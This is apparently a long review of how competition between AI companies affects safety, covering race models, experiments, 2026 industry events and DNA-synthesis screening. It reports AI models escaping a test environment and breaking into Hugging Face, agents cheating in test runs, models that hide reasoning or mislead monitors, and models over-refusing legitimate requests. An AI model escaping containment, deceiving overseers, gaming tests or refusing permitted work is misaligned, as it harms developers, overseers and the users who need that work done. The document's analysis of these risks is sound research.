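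The labs do best under the common rule, counting only their own losses. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the three labs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. He then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The result therefore shows how much a head start would have to be worth for labs to race this fast, but it is not evidence that real labs do.

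#### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

How much of the risk is due to competition depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer won a prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91 per cent. If each lab first had to count all the hazard it caused, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the prize would then account for the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

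Competition and a lab's undercounting of the hazard multiply each other, and either one alone would produce a much weaker race. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including the gain that competition adds, a better chance at the prize.

The answer also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan assumed a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the prize's average share fell to 44 per cent. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the neglect of other labs' losses would be enough to push research past the assumed 50 per cent without the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although that is not the risk given a full-speed takeoff. Somebody who thinks the risk is that low could accept the model and still doubt that rivalry for the prize is the main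 problem.

### Launching before the tests are finished

Companies also have to decide when to release a product they have built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled two firms that can either launch now or spend a period testing. If a firm launches an unsafe product, it pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. If it launches a safe one before its rival, it later keeps more than half of the market.

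In an example with invented numbers, two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is one in five. A safe product would earn $1 billion in each period from the whole market, while an unsafe one would cost $5 billion in damages. Launching now is a bad bet because, on average, it would earn $0.8 billion and cost $1 billion in damages. A period of testing would reveal for certain whether the products are safe, so a single owner of both would wait.

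Suppose, though, that a firm which launches first keeps 80 per cent of the market instead of 50. If the products are safe, the extra 30 per cent is worth $0.3 billion in the second period, or $0.24 billion after allowing for the chance that they aren't. This is more than the $0.2 billion expected loss from launching alone, so both firms launch. They share the early loss and neither gets a lead, so both are worse off than if they had waited.

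If the first firm kept only 70 per cent, its lead would be worth $0.16 billion, which isn't enough to justify launching alone. But if the rival launches too, the firms split the early loss and each bears $0.1 billion, so joining in is worthwhile. Each firm will therefore do what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both launch, a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. At 60 per cent, the lead would be worth $0.08 billion and both firms would wait.

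They also found that a race is more likely when the firms' products are similar. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits can expect a serious competitor.

Competition can also make firms too slow to launch. If tests miss many faults and the products are very similar, a firm learns most about its own product's safety by watching what happens to its rival's. Both may then wait for the other to launch first, even when a single owner would launch. This assumes that a firm can stop the damage by withdrawing an unsafe product. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for an AI that has escaped its developer's control, a risk that should not be tested by launching the product.

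### When rivals can watch and react

Labs in Gan's model choose a speed and keep to it, but real companies watch their rivals and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster cannot happen while both firms' AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once the leader's AI goes beyond that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

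The firms can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does, which is a fraction g of full speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β). They must weigh this gain against λ, the rate at which racing leads to disaster. When the danger grows with how far the leader has moved ahead of safety knowledge, λ is a kind of average. If λ is less than (1−g)(α−β), both firms do better when both race, and they will not keep pacing.

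Suppose instead that the rival will race whatever the leader does. In that case, a leader that slows down gives up more, (1−g)α, because its progress falls while its rival's doesn't. It will slow down alone only if λ is higher than (1−g)α.

Between these two values, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the range is 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which λ is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader waits for its rival to catch up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed down. If the rival then paces too, waiting leads to permanent safety. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which will happen, and researchers have begun to test such choices with human players, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised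 AI Race Experiment* (2026).

Each firm can keep the other pacing by promising to pace as long as the other does and threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat works only if a firm notices the breach in time. AI companies use models internally before the public sees them, so a firm that cheats could secretly build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh found that a long enough detection lag can break the agreement when λ is in the middle range. If λ is low enough, firms race even with perfect transparency, and if it is high enough, they can keep pacing even with long lags.

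This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of rivals adds to the danger. The results differ because a team that chooses only once can use this knowledge to work out how much safety it must sacrifice, whereas a firm that can react can also use it to catch a rival that cheats. Transparency should therefore help most while companies still have months or years to respond.

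The models also give different results for better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping level with safety. In Gan's model, it leads labs to speed up, because there is less hazard left for a delay to remove and so each month of delay is worth less to them. When Gan made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 66 per cent, but it would have fallen to 63 per cent if the labs had kept to their old speed.

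Rivals can restrain each other when the danger is high compared with their profits. Those profits leave out the harm to everyone else, so firms may not hold back even when the danger to the public is high.

### Do more competitors mean more danger?

In most of these models, a race is more dangerous when it has more competitors. In Gan's main case, with two labs, each accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 5 per cent of the hazard. That threshold rises to 8.3 per cent with three labs and 10.6 per cent with four. With four labs, each also puts as much computing power into capabilities as the model allows.

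Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, such as skilled staff and computing power, and a firm that uses more of its share for speed has less left for safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

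When enough firms compete, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Suppose that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion, and that otherwise the winner gains $100 billion. The winner can expect to lose $20 billion, but a firm that lets another win can expect to lose $60 billion. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but once the others are racing, each would rather win than lose. With fewer firms, the chance of catastrophe might be only 30 per cent, and the winner could expect to gain $40 billion.

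The researchers suggest in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, that this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. The executives' calls for common rules could be both sincere and self-interested.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found almost the opposite a year earlier. In Polborn's model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and so more likely to win, but beyond some unknown level it destroys everyone. A single developer would be the most careful, two would be the most reckless, and each additional one would make the developers more careful again.

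All the players end up equally reckless, because a player who is more cautious than the riskiest rival falls behind without making anybody safer. The most eager player therefore sets the level of risk for everyone. Additional competitors make that player more cautious, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest, while being wiped out is just as bad for the player however many others die too. In an even contest, the effect of a small advantage on the chance of winning is proportional to (N−1)/N², which is 25 per cent with two players, 16 per cent with five and 9 per cent with ten.

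The table compares Gan's main case with one of Polborn's examples. In Polborn's example, winning is worth a tenth of the loss from the catastrophe, and the strongest technology has a very large advantage.

| Competitors | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe in Polborn's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 81% | 32% |

The last column shows figures for the safest outcome rational players could sustain. Complete recklessness is always possible too, because no player gains by being careful alone.

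The two models have more in common than the table suggests. Gan's labs face the same (N−1)/N² when they try to improve their odds. The opposite results come from three other assumptions:

- **How much danger each developer adds.** In his main case, Gan divides a fixed hazard among the labs, so each new lab lowers the share that every lab causes and gives it less reason to slow down. Polborn's most reckless player bears the whole risk of loosening the restrictions further. Similarly, a team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues worries about its own AI only in the event that it wins, which is less likely in a crowded race.
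- **How big the prize is.** Polborn's proof requires that winning be worth no more to a player than the catastrophe would cost. In Gan's main case, the prize is three times what a lab is worth without it. Much of what a lab would lose in a catastrophe is then its chance of the prize, which shrinks with every new rival.
- **Whether dangers add up.** In Polborn's model, ten equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one, because only the loosest restrictions matter.

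Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The incentive to race was strongest with three labs and weaker with four or five, much as Polborn would predict. Total danger still rose with each additional lab, up to five, because each lab was another place where something could go wrong.

Polborn's third assumption fits his own historical example well. In the 1940s, some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that had been possible, the first bomb big enough to do it would have killed everyone, whoever built it, and if it was impossible, extra bomb-makers added nothing to this risk. AI developers may face some risks of this kind, such as whether anyone can control an AI above a certain level of ability, but many of the dangers grow with each additional company. Each one can lose control of its own model, have it stolen, or fail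 to stop a customer from using it to design a pathogen. For these dangers, a new competitor would have to make the others much more careful just to offset the risk it adds.

Even in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

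Adding resources is different from adding firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, they may put enough of the extra resources into safety to make AGI less dangerous. Policies that limit computing power could therefore take resources away from safety too.

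### What if every developer published everything?

One way to stop labs from racing is to make it impossible for any of them to get ahead. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. The labs then advance together, at a speed that depends on their average spending on capability research. He proves that, without being ordered to slow down, they would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

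With full publication, every lab finishes on the same day, so the prize stops mattering. Labs also stop neglecting the hazard they impose on one another. In an ordinary race, a lab can finish a month earlier by adding only its own one Nth of the industry's hazard. When everything is published, it can finish a month earlier only if every lab does, so it has to accept the hazard from the whole industry moving faster. The condition V = Nr + κ(N−1)π becomes V = r. In the main case, capability research falls to an average of 0.06 per cent of computing power, compared with 0.33 per cent if only the prize disappears.

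This is the same public-goods problem that holds back safety research, working for once in society's favour.

Real releases fall far short of this ideal. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, so labs still have some reason to race. Labs also keep some research private, and whoever does that research first still gains an advantage. Publishing a finished model therefore does little to slow a race if the methods for building the next one stay secret. Full publication would need enforcement, because a lab that secretly withheld one important discovery could get ahead of all the others.

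Gan notes that foreign rivals could read the findings too, but his model doesn't include those rivals. It also leaves out misuse, since the catastrophe it describes is an AI that escapes control. If labs published everything they knew about making AI better at biology, they might have less reason to race each other, but anyone who wanted to build a weapon could read it too.

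## Do people and companies race as the models predict?

Race models assume that competitors know the odds and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Researchers can test whether people choose this way by having volunteers play for money in games where the researchers set the odds. Companies are harder to study, since a rushed test or a missing safety report can have causes other than competition.

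### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 of the 471 people they recruited online. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

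Only winners and players who tied risked a setback that wiped out all their points. For those who had chosen Unsafe in every round, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. Those who had chosen it in a third of the rounds faced a third of that risk.

Two players who always chose Safe would each collect 59 points in a nine-round race. The table shows how many points each could expect if both always chose Unsafe, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on. The table's predictions come from a model in which players copy strategies that earn more, as rebuilt in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

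| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | Predicted share of Unsafe choices | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

People took fewer risks than the model predicts when the danger was low or moderate, and far more when it was high. Domingos and Han expected players to be more careful when the risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. They recruited the 10 per cent group later than the other two groups and, unlike them, mostly from South Africa, so even the gap between 64 and 56 per cent may not be due to the difference in risk.

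Part of the explanation may be that players can gain from choosing Unsafe occasionally at any level of danger, a strategy the model does not include. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 points, even with the maximum risk at 90 per cent.

Before the game, each player picked one of six gambles to measure their appetite for risk. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The best predictor of that choice was the rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

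The paper's title refers to another finding, with weaker evidence, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the detailed analysis, this pattern appeared after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, but it was statistically significant in only one of two versions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Domingos and Han also looked for the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, which makes a chance result more likely.

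In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported how language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and three Google Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent, compared with an average of 56 per cent for people. Claude Opus 5's choices depended much more on the level of risk than people's did, as it chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, so adding rivals didn't steadily increase its unsafe choices.

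These results depend heavily on the instructions, so they are better evidence of how prompts affect the models than of how racing works. When the researchers changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race.

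Neither experiment can show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. The unsafe option also paid more in each round, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival. The players' choices couldn't hurt anyone outside the game, although harm to outsiders is a main reason to expect AI companies to underinvest in safety. Real companies also have lawyers, regulators and employees who can quit, and unlike the players, they aren't told the odds.

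The human experiment is most useful for suggesting that safety shortcuts could spread by imitation. If managers respond to rivals as these players did, a company could copy a rival's shortcut even if its own managers don't like risk at all.

### Testing, safety reports and spending

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check a new model for dangers. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI said that automation had made testing faster. Both explanations could be true. Shorter tests are worse only if they miss more dangers, and one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

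Several companies also released models that year before publishing the usual report on safety tests and their results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

The public dates don't establish the companies' motives. OpenAI may have judged correctly that GPT-4.1 added little danger, since it already sold more capable models. Google described its early release as experimental. A report published weeks late does suggest that the company put the launch first, but a company without rivals might do the same to start earning money sooner.

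Outsiders know even less about spending. Leading developers don't regularly publish the share of their staff, money or computing power that goes to safety, and the 5 per cent in Gan's race model is an assumption. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received close to that amount.

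The most useful recent figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that monitoring the company's models during training and testing takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. A rival that skipped monitoring could use that substantial amount of computing power for something else. But the figure covers only monitoring, not safety research, and can't be converted into a share of OpenAI's budget.

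Changes to teams are a poor substitute for spending figures, because a company that breaks up a team may be cutting the work or moving it to other teams. For example, OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

### Do independent ratings show a decline?

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. The institute campaigns for more caution about advanced AI and helped fund the race experiment by Domingos and Han. The table compares the new grades with those from December 2025 and from the July 2025 edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The highest possible score in the latest edition is 4.3.

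| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
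| Mistral | not rated | not rated | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies rated in both summers scored higher in 2026, which counts against the view that competition is steadily eroding safety. But four companies' grades have fallen since December, and small changes may only reflect different indicators or reviewers. Risk can also grow while a company's grade stays the same, because the models became much more dangerous over the year. No company earned more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or escaping control.

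The nine companies' grades run from C+ to F even though they all compete to build similar products, so competition can't fully explain the differences. The leaders in AI tend to have the best grades. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team with a bigger lead can take more care, but leaders also have more money to spend on safety, which could explain their grades too.

Companies' beliefs about risk also matter. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and that alone could explain its low grade. At xAI, they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but they had only public information to go on because the company had not answered the institute's survey.

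A company's policies may also be a poor guide to how its models behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Gray Swan, the security company behind the tracker, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8 per cent. Google faces the same rivals with both models, so something other than competition must account for much of that gap.

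### Accidents and delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had missed some training runs in which models could use tools.

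A company might leave gaps like these because it was in a hurry or because it had misjudged where the danger was. The high cost of monitoring gave OpenAI a reason to economise, but no public document shows that anyone turned down wider monitoring because of its cost or because of a rival. Anthropic's models also got into outside systems during testing, after someone had left them with internet access in what looks like an ordinary mistake.

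OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". So a leading company can slow down, at least for a few weeks, while a close rival carries on.

The strongest version of the race argument, that no company can ever risk pausing, is therefore wrong. The pause fits better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader will slow down alone if the danger is high enough. However, it came after an embarrassing break-in, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have paused without one.

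OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability. By September it had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company strengthened its safeguards, restarted the large training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon, with access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers.

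Some of the work succeeded. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the delay may explain only part of the improvement.

Anthropic came to a different conclusion that August, arguing in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have decided this because it wanted to keep up with OpenAI, because its safeguards were better, or because its accident had been less serious. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic would have done with the same evidence and no rival.

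Competition for skilled researchers can also push AI companies towards caution, because a company that employees think is reckless may lose some of them to a rival. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

The US government ordered or requested some of the delays. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release because of national security concerns. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). These cases are weak evidence of how cautious the companies would be on their own.

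Withholding a model does not necessarily slow the race either. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many experimental versions it routinely trains. But its staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, producing data and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that withholds its best model but uses it to develop the next one could move faster than before.

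#### What happens when a company refuses?

The clearest case of a rival stepping in followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions because it was worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department cut back its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

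This shows that a company that refuses a customer can lose business and still not stop the activity it objects to. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so it may have judged that its own contract was safe enough. In any case, the dispute was over what a customer could do with a model, not how carefully anyone had tested it.

Ordinary customers can push for fewer restrictions too. In September, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after complaints about cost and refusals of legitimate requests, among other things, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Competition for customers probably encouraged the change. But if the original models were refusing harmless requests, fixing that was sensible and may not have made anyone less safe.

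The evidence is stronger that companies consider their rivals when they decide how careful to be. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited what competitors might do.

### What insiders say

Many people who work at AI companies say that competition makes them less careful. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the industry seemed stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", according to Fortune (2025). He argued that even a responsible lab has to speed up when others can cut corners to catch up.

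By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement described "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

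These insiders know far more than outsiders do about how their companies make decisions, and many of them risk annoying their employers by speaking out. They also have a reason to blame competition, since it is more comfortable to think that rivals forced you to do something dangerous than that you chose to do it. Employees who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of those who stay. Like the finance executives who admitted that they would cut research to meet a profit target, the insiders provide good evidence that the pressure exists, but much less evidence about how much safety work their companies would do without it.

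*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from September, is mainly about money. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and needed ever better models to justify their valuations. Critics told Axios that these incentives would always outweigh the push for safety.

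The sums are enormous, but they don't show that any company skipped a test. Some of the pressure would exist even without rivals, because a monopolist that had spent trillions of dollars would still want to earn the money back quickly.

The article also cites Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, who is more optimistic and believes people can work out how to expand AI safely through willpower. An executive who agrees with him might continue at full speed even without competitors, because they expect the technical problems to be solved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe AI can be expanded safely. He described companies in which employees constantly ask one another whether they should stop.

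In an account that appeared on 24 November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

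OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It added that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

If the account is right, both companies had so far been cautious and not released these models. The employees feared what executives might do next, so their fear isn't evidence that competition has already led to an unsafe release. Employees and executives may also sincerely disagree about the danger. The sources described models that hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, which would make such disagreements hard to resolve even in a company with no rivals.

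### What evidence would settle the question?

Before every launch, a company could ask its staff to write down the chance of a serious accident. If they repeatedly wrote one in 1,000 and accidents were much more common, they would be too optimistic. If they wrote one in 50 and the company launched anyway, it would be knowingly accepting the risk. If it accepted higher risks when a rival was about to launch than when none was, competition would be to blame for the difference.

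Companies already have much of the other information researchers would need:

- when testers received the final version of each model
- how long the tests were supposed to last and how long they did last
- which serious faults remained at launch
- how many staff and how much computing power went to safety each month

Researchers could use records from several companies to compare AI launches that faced a close rival with similar launches that didn't. They would have to account for how dangerous each AI model was, since a weak model needs less testing and may also attract less competition.

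Government orders could provide a better comparison, because they can delay one company for reasons unrelated to its rivals' safety work. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, Anthropic's competitors had more time. If they had used it to test their own models for longer than planned, that would be good evidence that competition had been keeping their tests short. But the government restricted GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, so OpenAI's behaviour in those weeks is weaker evidence than it might have been.

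The laboratory evidence would be easier to improve. To measure the effect of competition, Domingos and Han could have some people play for a fixed prize with no rival, while keeping the payments and the risk of a setback the same. In another version, an Unsafe choice could take money from people who aren't playing, which would show how much players care about harm to outsiders.

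## How do the same incentives work in biotechnology?

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to persuade a regulator that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. The delay is expensive and helps explain why companies run so few long cancer trials, but the requirement also stops companies from beating their rivals by selling patients an untested drug. A bad medicine would mostly hurt the people who take it, and regulators check medicines on their behalf.

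People have much less protection from a disease that someone creates with the help of a biotechnology product. Companies can generally sell synthetic DNA, machines that print DNA and AI models that design proteins without approval, because none of these is a medicine. Governments do restrict who may handle the most dangerous pathogens, and suppliers in more than 50 countries have to screen orders to comply with export controls, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025). But *Gene Synthesis Screening* (NSCEB, 2024), published by a commission that advises Congress, pointed out that American suppliers had no legal duty to act on a worrying order.

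In July 2026 the US government announced a new policy on high-risk biological research. Jay Bhattacharya, head of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that it would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). His list doesn't include the companies that sell researchers their materials.

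### How suppliers check an order

Synthetic DNA shows how far a market deals with this kind of danger on its own. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each order with "sequences of concern", such as genes that help a pathogen cause disease or that produce a toxin, before filling it. They also check that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material.

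If the software finds a match, an employee reviews the order, may ask the customer for documents such as an export licence, and decides whether to fill it. Most orders pass automatically, and suppliers reject few, according to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026).

Suppliers carry out these checks very differently. Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 suppliers and related organisations in late 2023 and found that no two seemed to screen in exactly the same way. Only seven regularly or randomly tested their own procedures, and very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police. These were probably some of the more careful organisations, because 14 of the 18 belonged to an industry group whose members promise to screen, and most of the 56 organisations the researchers approached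 didn't take part.

### A cheap safeguard can still lose business

Checking an average order of synthetic nucleic acids costs very little, according to figures from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). The figures are averages for orders longer than 200 bases, the letters of the genetic code.

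| Check | Average cost per order | Cost when software flags the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | £0.10 | £0.53 |
| Customer | £0.95 | £73 |

The average total of £1.05 is about $1.40. A typical order for a gene-length strand costs $70 to $210, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), so screening adds 0.7 to 2 per cent to the price. (Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work and helped pay for RAND's study, wrote the guide.) But checking a flagged order costs almost $100, which can be more than the price of the DNA, so the supplier can lose money on the order even if the customer turns out to be developing a vaccine.

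Even a small average cost matters when profits are thin. In an invented example, two suppliers charge $100 for the same strand, and the one that doesn't screen makes a profit of $5. Screening costs the other $1.40, more than a quarter of that profit, and leaves it with $3.60. If the supplier that doesn't screen cuts its price by $2, it still makes $3, but its rival would make only $1.60 by matching the cut. Suppliers face this problem more and more as synthesis gets cheaper. The DNA for one virus genome that cost $300,000 in 2002 would cost less than $1,000 today. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes screening as an increasing economic burden because the price per base is falling while the number of orders grows.

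Screening can also drive customers away. Beal and Alexanian warn that some prefer a supplier that delivers faster and asks fewer questions. A supplier must also decide how strictly to treat sequences whose danger experts dispute. Being strict may annoy a legitimate customer, but being lenient may lead a government to decide later that the supplier broke the rules. A working group of suppliers and other experts agreed on how to classify 76.4 per cent of the sequences it examined. It disagreed about 5.1 per cent and thought the rest too poorly understood to classify.

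AI could make customer checks much cheaper. Acelas and colleagues had five language models and two human experts verify customers, using 41 profiles based on real researchers. The best model made the right decision 90.2 per cent of the time and the humans 89.0 per cent. With a person still making the final decision, checking a customer cost $1.18 using AI and $14.04 without it. The sample was small, the humans were two of the paper's authors, and most of the AI set-ups failed to spot an invented company in a separate test of deception. The researchers also had to leave out several OpenAI and Anthropic models because their safeguards against biological misuse often made them refuse the work. Such safeguards can therefore make it more expensive for DNA suppliers to check their customers.

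### Who screens without a law?

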